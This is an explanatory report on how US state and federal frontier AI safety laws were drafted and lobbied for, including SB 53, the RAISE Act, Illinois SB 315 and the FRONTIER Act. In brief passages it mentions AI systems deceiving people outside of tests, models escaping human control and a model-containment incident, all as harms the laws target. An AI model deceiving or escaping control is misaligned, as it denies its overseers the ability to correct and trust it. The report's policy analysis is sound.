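Trade associations were less supportive of the bill than these companies. The Chamber of Progress, which represents technology firms, opposed it outright. In a letter quoted by the California Senate Rules Committee (2025), the group argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague, that published safety reports could help competitors and criminals, and that the bill could drive AI development out of California. It also objected to a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which had been in the early whistleblower bill but had since been removed.

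The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They quoted the working group's warning against size-based thresholds and asked for rules based on a model's risk instead. This was a serious argument, but such rules would have extended the law to small companies whose interests the same associations often invoke. They also objected to special whistleblower rules for one industry, and wanted developers not to be responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified. Wiener didn't make these changes.

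### The vote and the final duties

The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September. FastDemocracy lists 59 votes in favour, but the Senate's analysis, printed that night, gives 45 to 7, which looks like an early count. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan. No senator had voted against the narrow version of the bill in May.

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), his office presented the law as a way both to protect the public and to help the industry grow.

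Newsom approved SB 53 even though it has the feature he criticised most in SB 1047. It covers models according to the computing used to train them, with an added test of company size, regardless of whether anyone uses them in a high-risk setting. Its one concession to his concern about adaptability is an annual review in which the Department of Technology may recommend definitions based on what models can do. The working group may have persuaded him that disclosure was worth having even with imperfect thresholds. It seems more likely that he had always cared about how demanding the duties were and understated this in his veto message.

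The law requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft, responds to incidents and manages the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

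When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of any outside evaluators. A smaller frontier developer only has to publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Both must report critical safety incidents, and neither may make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

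The whistleblower chapter's procedures are stronger than its coverage. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers, send monthly updates on each investigation, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a hard standard to meet, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

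### Where the parts came from

The groups can most plausibly claim credit for the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. Both were in the early version of SB 53, which the three groups sponsored before the working group finished its report, and in SB 1047, which two of them had sponsored. CalCompute also suits Economic Security California Action's interest in corporate power, because it would give academics and start-ups the kind of computing resources that a few large companies now control. But the records don't show whether the groups, Wiener's staff or someone else first wrote these clauses.

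In its press release *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), Economic Security California Action credited the law to a multi-year campaign led by Wiener and the three sponsors. The campaign clearly kept the issue under discussion after the veto, but a participant's press release can't show how much of the law's text the campaign produced.

The working group's influence is clearest in the rules for updating the law's definitions. The group had written that thresholds differ in "determination time, measurability, and external verifiability". The California Legislature told the Department of Technology to consider how early a developer can know whether the law covers it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are the same three ideas in the same order, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The law also closely follows the group's recommendation to combine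 compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public.

Other ideas associated with the working group predate it. SB 1047 included safety plans, outside audits and whistleblower protections, which its sponsors and author had promoted before Newsom appointed any experts. The Secure AI Project wrote that parts of the required safety plan mirrored the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores how much developers disclose. The working group cited the same index prominently, so a clause that matches its report may have originated elsewhere.

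The companies influenced the law in two ways. They had already written voluntary safety frameworks, which the Legislature's findings describe as an industry best practice that not all developers follow consistently. SB 53 made that practice compulsory. Later, opposition from trade associations led to cuts in the bill. The link is clearest for the deletion of the words "in specific detail", for which the associations thanked Wiener. The link between OpenAI and the clause on federal incident reporting is weaker, because the only evidence is a resemblance.

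Newsom clearly influenced the law. He vetoed the strict bill, appointed the experts whose report Wiener used to justify the new one, and took part in the final negotiations. It isn't possible to attribute any particular amendment to his office.

The records also don't show who proposed the $1 million cap, the removal of contractors or the ban on local rules. The committee gave one explanation for all the September changes, that they addressed opposition concerns, and the trade associations' letter doesn't mention local rules. The official analyses don't explain why incident reports now go to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general. The reason may be that the state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, had estimated that its work under the bill would take eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it couldn't absorb the cost.

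## How did similar bills reach other states?

By July 2026, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws that share most of SB 53's definitions, often word for word. Similar bills had failed in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee. New York's governor made wording similar to SB 53's a condition of signing. In Illinois, AI companies wanted rules that matched those of the other states. Encode and the Secure AI Project, two of SB 53's sponsors, hired lobbyists to promote the Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee bills.

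### New York's RAISE Act

The first version of New York's law drew more on SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Democrat, introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in early 2025, and MultiState's *The RAISE Act* describes it as inspired by SB 1047. Bores told the IAPP that the bill mostly repeated voluntary promises AI companies had made to the Biden administration and at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and that it held them to "even less than what they promised."

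Encode publicly supported the bill. Its vice president of public policy, Adam Billen, argued that New York could avoid repeating lawmakers' failure to act on social media. The AI Alliance Association, whose members include IBM and Meta, replied that developers can't foresee every harmful use of their products and might stop offering advanced models in the state. The New York Senate passed the bill almost unanimously on 12 June 2025.

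Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, but only after legislators agreed to change it. New York governors often make such changes through a "chapter amendment", a second bill that the legislature passes the following year. In a memo quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and described the agreed changes as clarifications.

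The second bill, which appears on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page, repealed and replaced the entire article that legislators had passed. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that the result closely tracks SB 53 in many respects. Hochul signed the second bill on 27 March 2026.

The rewrite cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. It also shifted the heaviest duties from companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training to those with annual revenue above $500 million, the same threshold as in SB 53. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* pointed out that the original spending test would catch companies that train large models but earn nothing,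 as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is thought to do.

Some changes made the law broader. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to California's figure of more than 50. Gluck notes that the final text also dropped a requirement that the harm be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

Gluck's comparison shows that New York closely followed California. Both laws require developers to publish a framework covering the same ten subjects. The framework must describe how a developer "approaches" those subjects in California and how it "handles" them in New York. Gluck thinks this difference may not matter in practice. New York left out California's whistleblower protections and exempted universities' academic research.

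Encode had supported the stricter New York bill and co-sponsored the California law whose wording replaced much of it. Its support for both doesn't show that it suggested replacing the wording. The law firms describe an agreement between Hochul and legislators, and a governor who can veto a bill has far more power over its text than a group that supports it.

### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

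Illinois's SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill about predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, used it to carry a frontier AI bill announced on 13 May 2026. The Senate passed it eight days later by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it unanimously the following week.

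*Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the Senate's amendments to the bill reflected recommendations and requests from the state emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. The amendments delayed the main duties from 2027 to 2028, added requirements for the safety framework, and required large developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees. They also specified who could carry out audits and how auditors should handle confidential information.

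Schweikert doesn't say who asked for which change. The Republicans' leader, John Curran, had complained that nothing in the bill would stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor, so his party probably wanted the rules on qualifications. The agency had an obvious use for the fees. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, as one of the advocates who helped shape the bill. That is good evidence that the group influenced the text, though it doesn't show that the group drafted it.

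Illinois took parts from both earlier laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* protects the same narrow group of whistleblowers as California's law. From New York, Illinois took the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the higher penalty for repeat violations and the disclosure statement. However, developers must renew it every year instead of every two years.

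The annual audit was new to American law. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor that has experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may ban note-taking or require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

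SB 1047, the July 2025 version of SB 53, and Michigan's HB 4668 had already included outside audits. Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced the Michigan bill in June 2025, but the state hadn't enacted it when Illinois passed its law.

Dougherty writes that New York already required a single audit when a developer became large enough for the law to cover it. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists no audit requirement in New York's law, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says advocates had failed to keep audits in either earlier law. Dougherty may have had an earlier version of the RAISE Act in mind.

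Trade associations objected to the audits more than to anything else in the bill. Ninia Linero of TechNet told senators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, called the audits an expensive burden for companies with few or no lawyers. His complaint about cost is weak for now, because only developers with revenues above $500 million need an auditor. Kudon countered that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry.

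Wisor worried that the audits would check too little. An auditor asks whether the company followed the law and its own safety framework, so a company that follows an inadequate framework can pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. Wisor wanted outsiders to assess the models' risks and judge whether the models are ready for release.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on Monday, 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins gives the date as 7 July, but Dougherty reported from the ceremony in Chicago and published the story on the 6th. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026) also gives 6 July, citing the governor's announcement. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and safety frameworks don't become compulsory until a year later.

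### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported it

OpenAI and Anthropic testified for SB 315, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. By then, the bill would cost them relatively little. According to Latham & Watkins, a developer that already complied with the California and New York laws would need no significant new spending for more than a year. Most of SB 315 repeats SB 53, which Anthropic had said formalised what leading companies already did.

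OpenAI also wanted the states' rules to match. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the federal government was still well placed to lead on frontier safety, but that California, New York and Illinois could create a "de facto national direction of travel". In an article for the Daily Herald, OpenAI called this "reverse federalism in action", meaning that matching state laws would set the national standard instead of Congress. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states have about 20 percent of the country's population but 40 percent of its AI market.

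Kudon argued that the audits broke this plan, since the three states were supposed to follow the same framework in the first year. OpenAI supported the bill anyway and, in its article, praised the audits as a stronger form of accountability. That counts against the suspicion that OpenAI would accept only exact copies of SB 53.

OpenAI's position had changed. ClawdBytes' *Illinois lawmakers just passed America's strongest AI safety bill* (2026) reports that the company had previously supported legislation that would have shielded AI developers from liability. Its spokesperson, Chris Lehane, later said the blanket support had been an oversight and the shield had never been the company's position. OpenAI may sincerely have changed its mind about regulation, or it may have decided it would rather help write state laws than fight them one by one. Either motive would lead it to support SB 315.

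### Campaigns in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee

In early 2026, Republican legislators in three states introduced bills that combined frontier AI rules with child protection. Each would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The plans would have had to cover catastrophic risks, as in California, but also the risk of a chatbot encouraging a child to self-harm or causing severe emotional distress. Nebraska's bill extended the child-safety duties to chatbot companies with at least $25 million in revenue and a million monthly users, even if they didn't train frontier models.

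The focus on children had a political advantage because President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety. Senator Tanya Storer, who introduced Nebraska's bill, told a hearing that the bill therefore complied with the order, according to Unicameral Update's *AI safety regulations considered*. The trade association NetChoice disputed the same argument in Tennessee, saying the exception was narrow and didn't cover rules on catastrophic risk. NetChoice had the better reading on that point, since adding a chapter about children doesn't make a bill's rules on biological weapons a child safety measure.

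The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) traced the lobbying through public records. In Nebraska, Encode and the Secure AI Project hired the same law firm within days of each other in early January, and Storer introduced the bill on 15 January. The two groups spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there by mid-March, not counting their own staff's time. They also had registered lobbyists in Utah in the months before Representative Doug Fiefia introduced his bill, and in Tennessee before legislators introduced theirs.

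In January, Encode also gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign, days before he introduced the bill. It commissioned a poll that found broad support for the bill and used the results in mass texts urging Utah voters to contact their representatives. In Tennessee, the two groups ran an organisation called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which publicised another favourable poll.

The Examiner, a conservative outlet, stressed the groups' Democratic donors and former employers. Billen replied that Encode is nonpartisan and works "with policymakers at every level of government, across both parties". A Secure AI Project spokesman said the group supports legislators of both parties and that public support for AI rules "likely underpins much of the inbound interest" from elected officials. If officials contacted the group first, registering lobbyists before a bill appears would be ordinary preparation.

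The timing is good evidence that the groups coordinated and knew the bills were coming. It doesn't show that the groups wrote the bills, or that the donation bought Fiefia's support. His press release, carried in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, says the bill had "extensive input from AI experts and child safety groups", which could mean anything from advice to a complete draft.

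Nebraska's bill met no public opposition at its hearing on 9 February. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project testified for it, as did the attorney general's office and the Nebraska Catholic Conference. The committee then voted 7 to 0 to advance the bill with an amendment that replaced its entire text. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement* (2026) says the new text came from another senator's bill, which would have required humanlike chatbots to put their users' wellbeing ahead of profit. The amended bill failed when the legislature indefinitely postponed it on 17 April, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026).

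The White House opposed Utah's bill in a one-sentence memo dated 12 February, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, 2026). The memo called the bill "unfixable" and gave no legal reason. The bill never received a final vote.

Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) says the memo came days before the House majority leader had the bill "circled", or put on hold. But FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) dates the hold to 5 February, a week before the memo. The memo therefore can't have caused the hold, though officials may have applied pressure privately first. It probably made reviving the bill harder. The House speaker, Mike Schultz, said that he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the proposal.

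Tennessee's legislators tried to accommodate the White House. In April, Doris told a state advisory council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the text before the Senate incorporated its feedback (StateScoop, *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback*, 2026). Amendments narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk, excluded chatbots used in video games and customer service, and required companies to publish summaries of their safety practices instead of disclosing them in full. It isn't clear which of these changes the White House requested.

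The Tennessee bill did not pass despite the concessions, as TACIR, a state research commission, confirmed in its *Research Plan* (2026). The Senate sent its version back to committee on 15 April. The House passed the bill by 94 votes to 0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026), but it also needed the Senate's approval.

### The same clauses in three states

The wording of the bills is better evidence of a common origin than the dates on lobbying forms. The Illinois law, Nebraska's bill as introduced, and the version of Utah's bill that Fiefia proposed in late January all count some deceptive AI behaviour as a critical safety incident. All three use the phrase "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" to exclude deception during a test. Three legislatures are very unlikely to have chosen that phrase independently.

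| Subject | Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Nebraska LB1083 (as introduced) | Utah HB 286 (January substitute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological or nuclear weapon | "expert-level assistance" | "expert-level assistance" | "assistance" |
| Published plan | Describes how the developer "approaches" each subject | Describes this "in detail" | Describes this "in detail" |
| Child-safety duties | None | In the same plan | In a separate plan |
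| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Always reportable | Always reportable |
| Ordinary reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Updating the definitions | State agency recommends | Attorney general, by rule | State AI office recommends |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees who handle critical safety incidents | All employees, and job applicants | All employees |
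| Maximum penalty for large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |

Omitting "expert-level" would have made Utah's definition much broader. A model that gave a novice basic help with a weapon might have met Utah's definition but not the other two, although all three exclude information publicly available elsewhere.

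Nebraska's and Utah's bills also contain provisions that Wiener removed from SB 53 in September 2025, including detailed safety plans and a duty to report any theft of a model's weights. Nebraska's bill also lets the attorney general update the definitions, a power that Wiener removed from SB 53 at the same time. But both bills use the $500 million revenue threshold, which first appeared in SB 53 that month. Whoever prepared them evidently knew the final law and restored some of the provisions that Wiener had removed.

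Encode and the Secure AI Project are the most likely source. As sponsors of SB 53, they knew both versions and had reason to prefer the stricter clauses. But California publishes every version of a bill, so a legislator's staff could have done the same work. The bills list only the legislators who introduced them.

The Nebraska Legislature's *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act* (2026) directed the attorney general to weigh, among other things, the three tests for updating definitions that SB 53 had taken from Newsom's working group. The group's advice, which came from Californian academics, reached the Nebraska bill within about seven months.

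The Nebraska bill also shows signs of hurried editing. One clause is meant to let developers publish their risk summaries inside a longer document, but it cites the subsection on false statements instead of the one on summaries. Another refers to whistleblower reports under section 6, although the whistleblower rules are in section 7. Mistakes like these often happen when someone adds or moves sections in an existing text and misses a cross-reference.

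### Bills on independent verification

A separate group of state bills covers the organisations that check AI developers. Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would let the attorney general license independent verification organisations. Applicants would have to be independent of the AI industry and have rigorous methods for whichever risks they chose to assess. The attorney general could revoke a licence if the organisation lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. In October 2026, Kalkar and colleagues listed the bill still only as introduced.

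California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, takes a similar approach. Organisations apply to the Government Operations Agency and must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods". A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Neither SB 813 nor the Ohio bill requires developers to hire a verifier.

Companies that volunteer for Connecticut's pilot and pass verification can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues them. This incentive could reward careful companies, but it also gives any company a reason to look for the most lenient verifier. The state limits that risk by choosing the verifiers and setting the standards itself.

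Fathom promotes this model, but Kalkar and colleagues don't say that Fathom drafted the Ohio bill or SB 813. Both bills require independence and sound methods, but almost anyone designing such a licence would include those requirements, so the similarity doesn't show that Fathom drafted either bill.

Illinois will require audits but won't license the auditors, while California will license auditors but won't require audits. California's November report recommended doing both, and Curran's joke about his neighbour shows why a state might want to.

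## What have drafting groups achieved in the US Congress?

Congress has not passed any drafting group's bill on catastrophic AI risk. The groups' documented results are smaller. Three congressional offices accepted one group's edits to bills that later failed, and in 2026 two members of Congress narrowed a bill's preemption clause after several groups had criticized it. The Center for AI Policy left the fullest record of any group. It asked Congress for mandatory audits more than a year before Illinois adopted them.

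### The Center for AI Policy's two bills

The group began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. It hired Jason Green-Lowe as legislative director, and he remained responsible for writing and editing its model bill after he took over the organisation.

The Center for AI Policy released the first version of its *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in April 2024. The bill would have created a new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to regulate risky systems. It also covered permits, the monitoring of AI hardware, civil and criminal liability, whistleblower protection, and emergency powers against imminent threats.

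The second version, which the Center for AI Policy (2025) released a year later, kept the permits but assigned much of the checking to private auditors. Before deploying a frontier model, a developer would have needed an independent auditor to certify that its safeguards were good enough to prevent a catastrophe. A federal office, which this version called the Frontier AI Administration, would have reviewed the audit and could have demanded more safeguards before issuing a permit.

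Green-Lowe said the change was meant to make the scheme easier for Republicans, who by then controlled Congress and the presidency, to support, by reducing bureaucracy and administrative law. He also argued for compulsory audits because outside evaluators could test models only when companies let them, and they often got a rushed look at an early version. If a company needed a certificate to release a model, its evaluators could insist on better access. The company might still shop around for a lenient auditor, so the bill had a government office check the audits.

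The 2025 bill exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training, as well as AI systems with narrow uses. That was ten times SB 1047's training-cost threshold, so it would have exempted almost every start-up. It would also have missed dangerous models trained cheaply, and Governor Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 was that it had this same gap.

The rest of the bill dealt with what might happen if the permits failed or came too late. It would have required large data centres to meet minimum security standards and know who their customers were, and wholesalers to report selling 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. The group argued that the government couldn't enforce a pause in AI development without knowing where the chips were, and that compiling a list of their locations from scratch would take months, though it wasn't asking for a pause.

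The bill would have let a victim recover the full cost of a catastrophe from any company that helped cause it, so a developer couldn't have avoided paying by blaming a business partner with no money. Private groups could have sued only over disasters that caused at least $1 billion in tangible damage.

The bill's emergency powers were for AI systems already causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control, and it provided for compensating innocent parties. Green-Lowe thought that a government without such powers might overreact as easily as delay. Bullock similarly wrote in 2026, after the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable model offline, that officials had improvised with powers not designed for AI and had given the company no due process.

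### Was the bill too detailed?

One critic, responding to Green-Lowe's 2025 appeal for donations, argued that the bill read more like an agency's regulations than a statute. Its definition of a frontier model relied in places on a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The critic said the law might cover many models that nobody worried about as computing became cheaper, or miss the most dangerous ones if researchers found more efficient training methods. The critic wanted Congress to write broad definitions and let officials set the numbers.

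Green-Lowe replied that the bill already did this. Its rulemaking section let the administrator change any technical threshold by regulation, and a deputy administrator would have been responsible for keeping standards current. He was right about the thresholds, and the bill was more adaptable on this point than SB 53.

The critic said that the methods of governance were also too rigid. An administrator could have changed the threshold for an audit, but couldn't have replaced audits and permits with something else. Another reader asked why Congress couldn't just pass a new law, and the critic answered that legislators rarely repeal old ones. Green-Lowe agreed, but saw this as a reason to work on Congress, because a federal law would last longer than a president's executive order. Each side had a point, since a lasting law is an advantage only if it is well designed.

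### What 406 meetings produced

By spring 2025 Green-Lowe counted 406 meetings with congressional offices, or roughly four a week since the group began, with an average of about six full-time staff. The group had also held 20 events, some of them expert panels on subjects such as AI and music, which were partly a way to meet staffers who had never heard of the group.

In three cases, a congressional office accepted the group's suggested edits to the office's bill. Green-Lowe described the edits only in general terms, such as giving a safety office more power, keeping its officials financially independent, or assigning new powers to the right agency. He said naming the congressional offices would seriously breach Washington's norms. Outsiders therefore can't compare the bills before and after the edits, and must rely on the group's own account of its most important legislative result.

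None of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe blamed the 2023–24 Congress, which was unusually unproductive. The critic of the model bill agreed that Congress had been slow and dysfunctional, but pointed out that it had still passed many bills as parts of larger packages. Its slowness therefore only partly explains why the three bills failed.

The group also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the offices behind them quoted it in their press releases. Green-Lowe was especially proud of supporting a bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and said no other organisation was listed as endorsing it. The bill only directed NIST to develop standards, but he wrote that it would make federally funded laboratories verify their customers' identities. He admitted the mistake and said he had confused the bill with an order by President Biden. The error was small, but it is a reason to be cautious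 about the claims that nobody else can check.

Green-Lowe valued the model bill as a proof of concept, and said that neither Congress nor any other organisation had matched it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had published a one-page framework in 2023, and four other senators had turned a two-page framework into a bill in December 2024, but that bill dealt only with weapons of mass destruction. The model bill's complete text let staffers see what a broader law would involve, but by Green-Lowe's own account the bill had not found a powerful sponsor.

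He had already softened the group's requests to suit its audience. When the group's staff raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, he wrote, they got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", but when they proposed compulsory audits, they were invited back. By September 2026, when Sanders and Casar announced their bill, at least two offices had become willing to discuss a ban.

The group's money ran out before that change. In its 2025 appeal, it sought between $50,000 and $400,000 through one crowdfunding site. One reader gave $10,000. Another warned that established funders might have turned the group down for good reasons they wouldn't state publicly.

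Green-Lowe had argued that the offices that asked the Center for AI Policy for advice would do so again after a "warning shot", an alarming but survivable AI accident. The accidents of summer 2026 were of this kind, but by then the Center had stopped most of its work and other organisations were advising Congress.

### The Great American AI Act

The most important federal proposal of 2026 came from legislators. On 4 June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and four colleagues released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a 269-page discussion draft, a text that members publish for comment before introducing a bill. Bullock describes it as the product of months of negotiation between Obernolte, who had long wanted to preempt state AI laws, and Trahan, who wanted more oversight of AI companies.

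Much of the draft covered subjects unrelated to catastrophes, including school curricula, labour statistics and liquid cooling. The parts on frontier AI would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to regular checks by independent verification organisations. They would also have moved CAISI out of NIST and authorised $100 million a year for it, ten times its existing budget.

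The Commerce Department could have set a "minimum quality" for the published frameworks, which might have ended the practice of complying by publishing a few vague pages. The standard for verifiers was less clear. The text of the draft, Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), defines acceptable risk mitigation partly by the anticipated benefits of frontier AI, so verifiers would have had to judge how useful a model was as well as how dangerous.

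Bullock found two further gaps in the draft. It protected whistleblowers who reported a violation of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that was legal. It also didn't clearly require developers to act on an audit. CAISI could have penalised a company for refusing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but a company that cooperated fully might have been free to carry on even if the auditor concluded that its safeguards were worthless. Trahan's office signalled that it might fix both problems.

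The larger fight was over preemption. The draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Supporters could read this as covering only the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Bullock thought a court would read it more broadly. The Supreme Court once struck down a Californian ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, a court might strike down a state rule on chatbots for children if companies could obey it only by changing how they trained their models.

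Drafting groups and their allies publicly opposed this clause. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that Congress shouldn't pass it as written.

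### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, which contained the core frontier-oversight provisions of the June draft. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary published soon afterwards, noted that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject.

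The bill's duties depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) states that every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks. Large developers would also have to tell the government about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Licensed verification organisations would check the very largest developers. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day.

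State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and enforce the penalties. This would give states a role even where the bill preempted their own laws, but it wouldn't let them write stricter laws.

There is good evidence that outside criticism helped change the bill. Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases, carries a statement from Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing. The June draft had worried Purser, but she said that "after substantial engagement and feedback" the two members had produced the strongest AI safety proposal to date. She singled out the narrower preemption and the audit provisions. Purser was endorsing the bill, so she had a reason to be generous, but the bill did change, and its new bar on state laws came close to the compromise that Bullock had called reasonable.

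Credit is much harder to divide. Child safety advocates and many Democrats had also objected to the June draft, and Americans for Responsible Innovation had been advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state. Any of them could have persuaded her. No public account attributes a particular sentence of the FRONTIER Act to a drafting group.

The June draft's resemblance to the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill isn't evidence of influence either. Both rely on private auditors under a federal office, but so did other proposals, and California's SB 1047 had included outside audits in 2024. The influence of California's SB 53 is clearer, because the June draft copied its transparency provisions. If Encode and the Secure AI Project influenced the wording of those provisions, they influenced Congress indirectly.

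The bill then stalled in the House. In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a September markup, the committee session at which members amend a bill and vote on it. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam also wanted new rules on keeping models contained, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 September Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer urged House leaders to act immediately (Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

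### The Senate talks

Meanwhile, three senators were negotiating a separate bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. They never published a text, and most of what the public knows about the bill comes from anonymous aides and lobbyists.

Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described the bill's main idea as a "duty of care", which would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks.

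A few days later, Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a republished Reuters story, added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of a developer's precautions and send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators hadn't publicly defined which precautions would count as reasonable. A duty of care leaves much of that for officials and courts to decide later, so it can adapt to new dangers, but a developer may not know in advance whether it has done enough.

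The senators also disagreed about testing. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could assist cyberattacks or weapons development. Cruz had described a narrower aim of dealing with biological and nuclear threats.

Optimism about the talks didn't last long. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) predicted difficulties. Cruz had already cancelled one markup before the August recess to concentrate on child safety, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

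At least one outsider took part in these talks. Rozen's sources included a lobbyist "involved in the negotiations", but the article doesn't say whether the lobbyist represented an AI safety group, an AI company or someone else.

### The letter of 16 September

The letter that twenty organisations sent to Senate leaders on 16 September is the clearest public record of what the groups wanted from the Senate. Individuals also signed it, including Alex Bores, who introduced New York's RAISE Act, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

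In the letter as Americans for Responsible Innovation published it, the signers demanded binding government standards that states could exceed, and independent evaluation of models before companies deploy them, even if only internally. They called these demands the minimum they would expect from a federal framework, and left whistleblower protections and rules on children's chatbots for later.

These demands went further than the Senate proposal in some respects and contradicted it in others. A duty of care would make companies responsible for safety without necessarily telling them what standard to meet. Letting states go further was incompatible with the plan to block some state laws and with the FRONTIER Act's preemption, even in its narrower form.

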